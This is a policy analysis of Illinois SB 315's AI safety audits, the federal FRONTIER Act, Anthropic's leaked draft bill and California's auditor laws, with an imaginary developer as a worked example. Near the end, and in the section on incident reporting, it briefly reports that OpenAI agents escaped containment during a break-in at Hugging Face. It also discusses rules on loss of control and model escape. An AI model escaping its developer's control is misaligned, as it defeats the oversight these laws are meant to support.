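The act doesn't define "substantially complied". Lawyers normally use such language for someone who has met the essential requirements despite minor faults, but an auditor still has to decide which requirements are essential. A company could keep 60 of its 61 commitments but break the one to test for biological risk before release. It would score very well if the auditor simply counted commitments, even though that test may have been the main reason for having a framework.

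"Material deviations" raises the same problem, with greater consequences, because the auditor has to describe only the deviations that are material. In a financial audit, an error is material if it could affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts, and auditors often start from a percentage of profit or assets. There is no such figure for safety. If a company limits access to the weights to 40 engineers, adding one more is probably immaterial and giving access to 300 people probably isn't, but competent auditors could disagree about 55. They would also have to decide whether it matters that nobody misused the access. It shouldn't matter much, because the limit exists to prevent theft, and a company that exceeded it without a theft was partly lucky.

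The bill does not define "internal controls" either. Latham & Watkins suggest they could include a chief AI safety officer, oversight by a board committee, written procedures for escalating incidents, and regular internal compliance checks. This part of the audit report may be the most informative, because an auditor can describe a powerless safety team even when the framework is too vague to violate.

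### Publication, and what officials can read

The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to post a redacted copy and a short summary of the findings on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Because the 30 days start at receipt, the developer could delay publication by arguing over drafts.

The developer decides what to redact. As with its other published documents, it may remove only what is necessary to protect interests such as trade secrets and security, and it must describe what it removed. Excessive redaction would violate the act, but officials would struggle to prove it without seeing the missing text.

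The company must keep the unredacted report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". Wilson Sonsini read "a frontier model" as the relevant model. Read literally, the phrase could mean any frontier model, in which case a company that always has one deployed would have to keep its reports indefinitely.

SB 315 is less clear on whether officials can ever read the full report. One clause gives the agency and the Attorney General access on request, but only "with redactions". DLA Piper concludes that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy. But another clause exempts from Illinois's public records law "any unredacted version" that the agency or the Attorney General possesses, as well as any of the auditor's working papers they receive.

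The two clauses don't strictly conflict. Officials might obtain a full report because a company volunteers it, an employee leaks it, or a court orders the company to hand it over, and the exemption would then keep it from the public. But the exemption doesn't give officials the power to demand the full report.

The access clause is still odd, because by the time officials make a request, they should already have the redacted report, which is public online. The clause adds something only if officials can get a version with fewer redactions. The Attorney General could argue that they can, because a developer may redact only what is "necessary" to protect its secrets, and showing a secret to an official who must keep it confidential rarely endangers it. That argument is reasonable, but the clause may well be left over from an earlier draft. The drafting is careless elsewhere too. The same list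 of exemptions covers employees' reports made under Section 30, although the whistleblower rules are in Section 20.

### What follows from a bad audit

Section 25 lets the Attorney General seek a civil penalty on the same four grounds as California's SB 53, and adds a fifth, failing to have the audit performed. Penalties are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. A bad audit result isn't itself a violation, so the Attorney General would have to prove the breach in court and couldn't just point to the auditor's opinion.

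| What the auditor finds | Can the Attorney General seek a penalty? |
|---|---|
| The company broke a promise in its framework | Yes |
| The framework omits one of the ten required topics | Yes, because the document isn't compliant |
| The company misled the public about catastrophic risk | Yes, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith |
| The company skipped its yearly review of the framework | Not on that ground alone, unless the framework promised the review |
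| Internal controls are weak | Not on that ground alone |
| The company ignored last year's recommendations | Not on that ground alone |

A favorable audit doesn't protect a developer from penalties either. The auditor assesses whether the developer "substantially complied", but the penalty applies if it "fails to comply", so a developer could be penalized for a deviation described in a favorable report.

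The act sets no penalties for auditors. SB 1047 would have let California penalize auditors who knowingly misrepresented something important. In Illinois, a dishonest auditor would risk liability under ordinary fraud law and its contract, as well as damage to its reputation. A developer that knowingly hired a friendly, compliant auditor could face more serious consequences if the Attorney General showed that the audit wasn't independent.

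Private parties can't sue under the act, but Akerman considers it an open question whether they could use a violation to support other claims, such as one under a consumer protection statute. The published reports would help them, and Cooley warns developers that audit findings may become evidence in litigation and guide regulators. This could lead companies to press for blander reports.

Registration has a separate penalty. The emergency management agency fines companies $1,000 a day for a missing or uncorrected disclosure statement, so a company that failed to file for a year would owe $365,000, plus any unpaid fees.

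SB 315 gives employees stronger protection than they get in California. It amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to bar employers from retaliating against any employee who in good faith discloses a violation of SB 315. The amendment doesn't limit who may receive the disclosure, so it would probably protect an engineer who told the auditor about 260 unauthorized accounts.

A developer could also challenge the act itself. Akerman expect arguments that it is unconstitutionally vague, compels speech and burdens interstate commerce, but doubt that any would succeed. Courts tolerate more vagueness in civil regulation than in criminal law, and an audit report mostly concerns facts about a company rather than its opinions.

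### When federal rules can replace the state's

Section 17 lets a developer comply with SB 315 by following federal rules that the emergency management agency has designated as equivalent. Wilson Sonsini notes that similar clauses in California and New York cover only incident reporting. In Illinois, the federal rules must also address catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways and require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

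The required federal audit must cover the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting". Illinois's audit doesn't generally cover incident reporting, so a federal audit with the same scope might not qualify.

No federal rule requires such audits, so the agency has nothing to designate. The voluntary review of new models that President Trump set up in June 2026 wouldn't qualify. If Congress passes an audit law that leaves state law in place, a developer could avoid a second audit in Illinois by declaring that it will follow the federal law.

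Breaking the federal rule would then also violate the state act. Akerman notes that the Illinois Attorney General might enforce a federal requirement that federal officials had chosen not to enforce. But the penalty section doesn't list this kind of violation, so the Attorney General would probably have to fit it under one of the five existing grounds.

### One developer's first audit year

Tamarind is an imaginary developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue and an office in Chicago. On 18 December 2026, it files its disclosure statement and pays its fee so it can operate in Illinois from 1 January. It doesn't need a framework under Illinois law until 2028, but it already publishes one for California. When it releases a model in March 2027, it puts its risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which only Illinois requires.

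In September 2027 Tamarind looks for an auditor. Its first choice, a large accounting firm, owns a small stake in the company through an investment fund, which rules the firm out. Tamarind settles on a cybersecurity auditing firm that has two former AI safety researchers on contract.

Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the duty begins, and Tamarind holds one in November. The auditors point out that they can't check Tamarind's promise that only "essential staff" can access unreleased weights, so Tamarind changes the wording to 40 named engineers, though the act would have allowed the original. The auditors will now be checking a promise they helped to write, which raises a concern about their independence, but the act doesn't forbid it.

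The framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028. On 14 February, Tamarind hires the firm for a fixed fee. In late April, during a rush to launch its new flagship model, managers give 300 people access to the weights. The model goes on sale on 9 May, and nobody outside the company notices anything wrong.

The auditors arrive on 11 September. They work in a locked room, on a company laptop, and may not take their notes home. When they ask for the access logs, Tamarind's lawyers offer a one-page summary. The auditors reply that they can't check the 40-person limit without seeing who had access. They get the logs after two weeks.

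Tamarind receives the signed report on 13 November. The auditors conclude that Tamarind substantially complied with Section 10, with one material deviation. For 16 days, 300 people had access to weights that the framework reserved for 40. The managers' reason was that the launch team needed to fix a fault quickly. The auditors recommend software that would automatically block any account beyond the 40 allowed.

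On 13 December, the last permitted day, Tamarind publishes a summary and a redacted report, and sends the redacted report to the state. Tamarind has removed both numbers and the dates on cybersecurity grounds. The public learns that Tamarind exceeded its own access limit, but not by how much or for how long.

In January 2029 the Attorney General's office asks for the report and receives the same redacted copy. It has to decide whether to sue over a breach without knowing its size. If it sues, it can ask the court to order Tamarind to hand over the logs and the full report. If it wins, the penalty for this breach is probably at most $1 million, since a court is unlikely to treat each of the 260 extra people as a separate violation.

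Tamarind must also hire an auditor for 2029. It can ignore the recommendation about blocking accounts, but the next auditor can ask for the logs again, and a second breach could cost Tamarind up to $3 million.

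## The FRONTIER Act and rival federal drafts

The FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in the US House of Representatives, would make the biggest AI developers hire government-licensed firms to judge whether their safety measures are good enough. Auditors under Illinois law will mostly check whether a developer did what it had promised. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model, and it would displace much of the frontier AI law in California, New York and Illinois.

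Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a much longer discussion draft that they had released in June. Anthropic has circulated a rival draft in Congress, and Politico published that draft in October.

### Three sizes of developer

The text that the U.S. House of Representatives published sorts developers into tiers by revenue and spending on AI development, both measured over the previous 36 months. A developer in a higher tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

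| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration, regular reports on risk from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Ongoing assessment by a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |

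Because the bill counts spending, it covers some companies that California's main duties do not. A lab that earned $60 million and spent $3 billion over three years would be a large developer under the bill, but not in California, where revenue must exceed $500 million in a single year. A lab that spent $5 billion before selling anything would not be subject to the main duties of either.

The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. That limit is odd, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If they could one day train a dangerous model with half the computing power of today's threshold, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

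### Minimum rules for safety frameworks

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days after enactment to set minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks. No California official has this power. Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, notes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a bare, general framework, and that the state can't realistically make it provide more. Bullock was discussing the June draft, which contained a similar rulemaking power. Federal rules could require a company to express its danger thresholds as test scores, for example, or to state how many people may access a model's weights.

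According to the sponsors' summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, frameworks would have to meet the minimum requirements. But the section of the bill that requires frameworks never mentions those requirements, and the bill's penalties apply only to breaches of that section. A company with a substandard framework could therefore argue that it owed no penalty. A court might well reject that argument, since minimum requirements that bind nobody would be pointless, but adding one sentence to the bill would settle the question.

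Every large developer would also need a yearly audit of compliance with its own framework. Most of this clause matches Illinois's nearly word for word, including the undefined phrase "substantially complied", and these auditors wouldn't need a licence. They would have better access than in Illinois, though, because the bill gives them a right to personnel and systems as well as documents. Officials would see more too. A developer that redacts a published report would have to send the under secretary an unredacted copy. (Another clause gives the under secretary only a redacted audit report on request, which makes little sense if the full one has already arrived.)

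### What counts as acceptable

An IVO would assess whether a very large developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits of a frontier model" outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both.

This is a cost-benefit test. Suppose a developer expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits, and the IVO thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the model will help someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths. If the IVO values each life at $10 million, the risk costs $10 billion and the mitigation is acceptable. But if the chance is one in 100, the risk costs $100 billion and the same mitigation is unacceptable. It is doubtful that anyone can estimate such a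 probability to within a factor of ten.

The benefits are almost as hard to estimate. The bill doesn't specify whose forecast counts, how many years it covers, or whether a model gets credit for benefits that rival models already provide. The developer will know the most about its product but will also have a strong incentive to be optimistic.

Another problem is that the test compares total benefits with total risks. In negligence cases, courts often consider whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. Under the bill's definition, the developer in the example could leave out a $1 million safeguard that would halve the risk, because the benefits exceed the risk either way. The definition also allows more danger from a more useful model. Some trade-off like this is unavoidable, but a safety law should at least require the cheap precautions. The bill requires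 the licensing rules to include minimum requirements for assessments, and the under secretary could perhaps use these to require such precautions.

Despite these faults, the test addresses a question that a compliance audit leaves out. Suppose a framework treats a model as dangerous at hacking only if it can break into a well-defended bank without help. The company's new model can't do that, but it can shut down the computers of most hospitals. A compliance auditor would find no fault, because the company ran the promised test, the model scored below the threshold, and managers followed the procedure for that score. An IVO would have to consider whether the threshold was too high, and could report a deficiency even though the company had kept every promise.

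The IVO's conclusions would be less predictable than an auditor's, though, because competent IVOs could disagree about whether a model's benefits justify its risks.

### Licensing the IVOs

To get a licence, a firm would submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it would recommend and check corrective action. The under secretary would have to find that the firm was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate. These plans, rather than the bill, would therefore contain the detailed audit criteria.

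Bullock expects auditors in Illinois, where they need no licence, to compete over who causes their customers the least trouble. Developers would also choose their own IVOs under the FRONTIER Act, but an IVO that won business by being lenient would risk its licence. The under secretary would have to revoke the licence if, for instance, the IVO lost its independence, its methods became obsolete, or a model it had verified turned out not to meet the standard. In that last case, the IVO could keep its licence by proving that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out, which gives IVOs a strong reason to document problems.

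The bill makes a licensed IVO immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, except where its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A plaintiff would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and a business that lost only property could not sue the IVO. Without some protection, perhaps no firm would take the work, since one disaster could bankrupt it. But the bill sets no fine for an IVO that knowingly misstates its findings, so the main sanction for a dishonest firm would be losing its licence.

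The IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not negotiate over the wording before an official saw it. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO would have another seven to give an opinion on whether that response was adequate. Officials could read the full report and its supporting materials, and the under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time. If new information invalidated an earlier favorable finding, the IVO would have seven days to report it.

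All this would begin one year after the under secretary first licensed an IVO able to take on a client, but the bill sets no deadline for granting a licence. An administration that disliked the scheme could write the rules on time, license no IVOs, and postpone the assessments indefinitely.

### After a failing assessment

The bill would penalize a developer for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access, or misreporting its findings, but no clause requires the developer to achieve acceptable levels of mitigation or to carry out the IVO's recommendations. If the IVO concluded that the hospital-hacking model fell below the standard and recommended better safeguards, the developer could reply within 14 days that it intends to change nothing. Even if the IVO called this reply inadequate, the developer would apparently have complied with the whole section once it sent that opinion to the under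 secretary and published a redacted report, as the bill requires.

Bullock found the same weakness in the June draft and asked for a clear statutory power to enforce. The FRONTIER Act does tell the under secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", and an under secretary might use that phrase to make developers act on recommendations. But the phrase appears among the rules for licensing IVOs, so it could equally refer to corrective action by an IVO. Bullock also warns that courts have become skeptical of agencies that read their powers broadly.

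A failing report would still embarrass the company, and plaintiffs could quote it after an accident. If the IVO thought the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

### Fines and lawsuits

A developer that broke the bill's reporting, audit or framework duties could owe up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. The imaginary Tamarind, which exceeded its own access limit for 16 days, could owe up to $16 million. Smaller frontier developers would also face these penalties, unlike under the three states' laws. A large developer operating without a current registration would owe $10,000 a day.

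The US Attorney General could sue for penalties and an injunction, as could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the federal reports. This power to sue would partly make up for the loss of the states' own laws. Federal suits would take priority, however. A state couldn't sue over violations already covered by a federal suit, and a later federal suit would pause the state's case. If the federal government then settled cheaply, the state might have no way to continue.

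### Emergency orders

An emergency order requires an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm, so on a literal reading, a model that creates such a risk today would qualify even if any disaster was probably years away. A developer would reply that "imminent" must require something more than the existence of a catastrophic risk.

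The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The order would lapse within 45 days unless the Secretary made a written finding and issued a final order. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. Orders would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid an order by fine-tuning and renaming the model.

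Until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could block a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. The developer could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence, but the Secretary would also appoint the hearing officer or hear the case personally. A company could therefore lose more than a month of revenue before any judge considered whether its model was dangerous. The federal district court in Washington could then overturn a final order if, for example, it was arbitrary or unlawful.

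Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. A person who willfully broke one, or directed others to, could also face a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation and ten years in prison.

The same section would also restrain the government, because no federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk by any other means. On 12 June 2026, Bullock writes, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. If officials tried that again under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic could sue to have the restriction declared unenforceable. Officials might try to avoid this by giving a different reason for the restriction, such as ordinary espionage.

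### Which state laws would go

The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, and control their own governments' use of AI.

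The sponsors' summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets, but the clause would leave parts of them intact.

| State rule | Likely result under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| Publishing safety frameworks and transparency reports (all three states) | Displaced |
| Reporting critical safety incidents to the state (all three) | Displaced |
| Yearly audit (Illinois) | Displaced |
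| Registration of large developers (New York, Illinois) | Probably displaced |
| Following one's own framework (all three) | Arguable, because this duty isn't disclosure, auditing or incident reporting |
| Protection of whistleblowers (California, Illinois) | Probably survives |
| General negligence, fraud and unfair competition law | Survives |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models (none in force) | Apparently still open to the states |

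Under the clause in the last row, a state could apparently ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk, as New York once planned to, but it could not require the audits that would help it find violators. A state rule that put duties only on auditors, such as California's planned auditor register, might still be allowed because the clause protects only developers.

The word "new" could also be disputed. California might argue that SB 53's duties aren't new because they have applied since January 2026. The sponsors plainly intended the clause to cover those duties, and it bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, but judges sometimes follow a law's wording over its sponsors' intent.

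A more practical worry is that developers might have no enforceable duty to publish a framework, under either state or federal law, for the first year after enactment. The preemption section has no start date of its own, so it would apply on enactment, while federal frameworks and audits would not be due for another year.

In return, the country would get better incident reporting than California has. Under the bill, a loss of control or unauthorized access to model weights would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would have struggled to argue that the break-in at Hugging Face was too minor to report, if the models involved had been trained with enough computing power to be frontier models.

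### The Great American AI Act draft

The discussion draft of June 2026 had 45 sections, on subjects from school curricula to labor market data. Its safety provisions would have created licensed IVOs and required transparency and incident reports, much as the FRONTIER Act would. The draft would have put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing federal office, in charge of these provisions, given it $100 million a year, and moved it out of the federal standards laboratory. Bullock does not list emergency orders among the draft's safety provisions.

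Its preemption clause was much broader than the FRONTIER Act's but would have expired after three years. It covered any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The scope of that phrase was unclear because no earlier federal law uses it. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but opposed passing it as written because of this clause. He would have accepted narrower preemption, with federal rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting replacing state rules on the same subjects.

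The FRONTIER Act comes close to that bargain, but its preemption clause never expires. If the federal scheme worked badly, the states would have to wait for Congress to fix it.

### Anthropic's draft

In June 2026, Anthropic had called for governments to have the power to block dangerous AI releases, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Anthropic's draft bill would create that power but make it hard to use. To block a release, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The risk would have to meet the same casualty or damage threshold as in California's law and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

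The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or outside evaluators, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). The court would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Encode's Nathan Calvin notes that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

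If an evaluator discovered that a popular model was helping an unknown group make a pathogen, either bill would give the evaluator up to 72 hours to alert the government. The FRONTIER Act would then let the Secretary suspend the model the same day. Under Anthropic's draft, government lawyers would first have to assemble a detailed case and convince a judge who owed no deference to the evaluator's findings. Judges can act within hours in an emergency, but they would be reluctant to shut down a product with millions of users on evidence they had just received.

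Anthropic lost access to its own market overnight in June, so it understandably wants a judge involved. But the FRONTIER Act's time limits, hearings and exclusivity clause already address part of that danger, and Congress could address more by letting a court review provisional orders within days.

Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Bullock expects this to produce the least demanding audits at the lowest price, which is essentially his objection to the Illinois system. The draft would displace roughly the same state laws as the FRONTIER Act and, according to Hashim, would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. That would rule out the release ban that the FRONTIER Act apparently leaves open. With those state laws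 displaced and no federal rulemaking, only Congress could make the rules stricter.

Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and the risks of automating AI research.

After the leak, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, wrote that the company had shared the text with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its policy ideas in bill form (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He did not make the same promise about licensing evaluators or the court procedure, though Hashim reports that he suggested future proposals would address some of the other complaints.

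### Where the bills stand

None of the three texts is close to becoming law. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee the day it was introduced, and neither appears to have voted on it. In June, the Science Committee approved a separate Obernolte bill that would give the federal AI standards office a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan don't appear to have introduced the full Great American AI Act, and no member of Congress appears to have introduced Anthropic's draft.

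Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pushed for a committee session in September to amend the bill and vote on it. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that he wanted to add language on model containment after the Hugging Face break-in. The bill as introduced would require developers to report a loss of control, but would not specifically require them to keep a model from escaping during tests. The under secretary's minimum rules for frameworks might cover containment, though an express duty would be safer.

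The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that hasn't become law by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

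## California's rules for auditors and its proposal for evaluators inside companies

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws on auditors of AI systems. Under SB 813, the state will designate expert auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). Under AB 1405, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law will have to register. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, a much more ambitious bill under which the state would assign evaluators to work inside the largest AI companies.

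### A voluntary title and a compulsory register

California's Government Operations Agency will run both schemes. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduce the final texts.

| | IVO (SB 813) | Registered auditor (AB 1405) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Agency must set its rules by 1 January 2028 | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
| How to get in | Apply, and show expertise, sound methods and independence | File information and pay a yearly fee |
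| Needed in order to work? | No | Yes, for audits of compliance controls |
| Reports to the state | Yearly, on its own methods, funding and governance | Updates within 90 days of a material change |
| Must developers hire one? | No | No |

An IVO must convince the agency that it is competent, but an organization can do the same work without being designated an IVO. Transparency Coalition calls this a state licensing process for IVOs, which overstates it. Auditors must register, but nobody tests their ability before adding them to the list. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to California's "new audit requirements", although SB 813 expressly states that no developer has to engage an IVO or undergo an audit.

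Auditors have to register if they conduct a "covered AI audit", which examines the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A firm that checks whether a large developer follows its frontier AI framework would have to register, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks. A lab that only tests whether a model can help design a pathogen probably wouldn't have to register.

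### How SB 813 selects IVOs

The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess a model's risks and choose suitable methods, whether it has enough technical experts, how it manages conflicts of interest, and whether it is free from the control of the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept payment from those companies at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

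The criteria mention operational and management dependence but not financial dependence. The EU's Code of Practice rules out all three. An IVO that earned 70 percent of its income from one developer would have to explain how it keeps that money from affecting its judgment, but the statute wouldn't automatically disqualify it. The agency could, and probably should, set a limit in its own criteria.

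Before settling the criteria, the agency must hold working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know which tests are worth running, but their employers would have to undergo any demanding tests.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. These must take account of conflicts of interest, false statements in applications or audit reports, poor documentation, failures to follow appropriate standards, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. Including cybersecurity is sensible, since an IVO may hold a detailed list of a model's weaknesses.

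Each IVO reports yearly to the agency and the Legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after designation. The report covers methods, funding and governance, but it doesn't have to include findings about any model or company. Legislators could therefore learn how an IVO tests for cyberattack risk without learning that a model failed the test.

### AB 1405's stricter independence rules

AB 1405 bars an auditor that has any financial, business, employment or other relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence. Illinois bars only auditors with a "financial interest", which it doesn't define. The difference matters for an evaluation lab that earns a quarter of its income from testing one developer's models. California makes an exception for reasonable pay for the audit itself, but not for testing fees, so the developer's rivals or the agency could argue that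 the lab must turn down that developer's audit.

Auditors also may not evaluate their own work. In the Illinois example, Tamarind's auditors helped it replace a vague access rule with a limit of 40 engineers. If they had "materially designed" that control, California would bar them from auditing it. Auditors can probably point out that the old wording was impossible to check, but proposing the new limit is riskier.

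The final act restricts job changes less than earlier versions did. Those versions would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The act bans job talks only during the audit, so an auditor could sign a favorable report and start negotiating with the developer days later. It keeps some of the restriction on people moving from developers to audit firms. A firm can't assign an audit to anyone who worked for the developer on the same subject in the previous 12 months.

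The auditor must give the developer a report containing:

- the scope, objectives and results of the audit, with the documentation behind the results;
- suitable fixes for each deficiency;
- whether the developer adopted and followed the internal safety rules within the audit's scope;
- anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any material gaps in its evidence or access;
- a signed statement that the audit complied with the act.

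The list of gaps is useful because a developer that withheld its access logs couldn't present the result as a complete audit. But the act doesn't require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state, so unless another law does, the developer may be the only one to read it.

The agency can investigate when it receives a complaint. It can remove an auditor from the register for any violation, after notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision, and it can also refer the case to the Attorney General. The act protects an auditor's employees who report misconduct, which matters because a developer with a lenient auditor has no reason to complain. The act sets no specific penalty for auditing without registration.

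Licensed accountants can follow their profession's standards instead of AB 1405's rules on independence and reports, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them. Those standards already cover independence and competence, so the exemption weakens oversight less than it might appear to.

The cost could be a bigger problem for small firms. The agency estimated that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). Registration fees may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme, but if 50 auditors split a $5 million cost equally, each would owe $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a small evaluation lab might decide to stick to testing models.

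### Illinois audits of Californian companies

Illinois's yearly audits will cover companies based in California, such as OpenAI. The auditors will examine many of the controls that these companies need in order to comply with SB 53, so the auditors may also have to register in California from 2029.

AB 1405 does not apply to audits required by another statute if that statute "becomes operative prior to the effective dates" of AB 1405's rules. Illinois's audit duty starts a year before registration becomes compulsory, but a year after AB 1405 presumably takes effect. Either date could be the relevant one, so the exemption may or may not cover Illinois's audits.

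If California's rules apply, they may conflict with Illinois's. California requires auditors to keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years, but Illinois lets developers stop auditors from copying or removing material. An auditor would have to settle this with the developer before starting work. California's rule is better because an auditor who keeps no evidence can't defend its conclusion later.

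### What SB 813 lost on the way

An early version of SB 813 would have given some legal protection to developers whose models were certified as safe. According to the summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", for renewable three-year terms, to certify models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care.

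The presumption was rebuttable, so a victim could still have won. If a certified model had helped criminals shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital would have had to prove that the developer was careless despite the certificate, using evidence mostly held by the developer. This would have given the developer a good reason to pay for certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier.

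Legislators dropped the presumption when they replaced the Attorney General's role with a state AI commission. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes this version of the bill, dated 5 January.

By June, the bill gave the commission seven members and the job of setting two kinds of standard. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a minimum compliance standard, which would have covered what state law already required, and an advanced safety standard. The advanced standard would have gone further, including by covering whether a model's risk was appropriate given its purpose and the likelihood and severity of harm. IVOs would have specialized in this harder assessment, so an IVO could have found a model too risky even if its developer had broken no law.

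The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have enough expertise to judge standards for every industry that uses AI. That was a fair criticism of the commission, though hiring more specialists could have addressed it. The final law dropped the proposed commission and both kinds of standard. The agency must still consider existing standards when it decides who qualifies as an IVO, but it doesn't have to decide how safe a model should be.

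The only legal reward that remains is a clause about evidence. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit of the system to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The hospital could respond by asking what the audit found.

*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework". The law doesn't require developers to take part and offers them little legal protection, so they have little reason to volunteer. Demand for IVOs may have to come from elsewhere. For example, Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", and a California designation would be decent evidence of that.

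The Assembly committee supports building the auditing profession before requiring audits because it thinks earlier audit requirements failed mainly for lack of an established answer to who could do the audits and by what standards. In July, it listed several California AI bills that had once contained audit requirements, including SB 53 and bills on companion chatbots and health care, and noted that none of these requirements had become law. SB 813 and AB 1405 address who can do the audits but do little to set the standards.

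### What the ASSURE Act would change

AB 1 would rewrite SB 53. The new computing threshold comes from a commentary on the bill in Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026). The other new figures come from the *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office.

| Subject | SB 53 | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold for a frontier model | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
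| Test for a large frontier developer | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | One hour |
| Outside checker | None | Evaluators assigned by the state |
| Emergency orders | None | Office of Emergency Services |

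The spending test would cover a start-up that had raised $2 billion from investors but sold nothing. Most of SB 53's duties do not apply to such a company. The new computing threshold matches the EU's.

AB 1 would require developers to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally or releasing it. The bill also counts recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI, as a catastrophic risk. A company could use a model this way without ever releasing it, so an assessment only at release would come too late. OpenAI was still evaluating its agents when they escaped in July's break-in at Hugging Face, so the rule would have helped there only if it covered models being tested.

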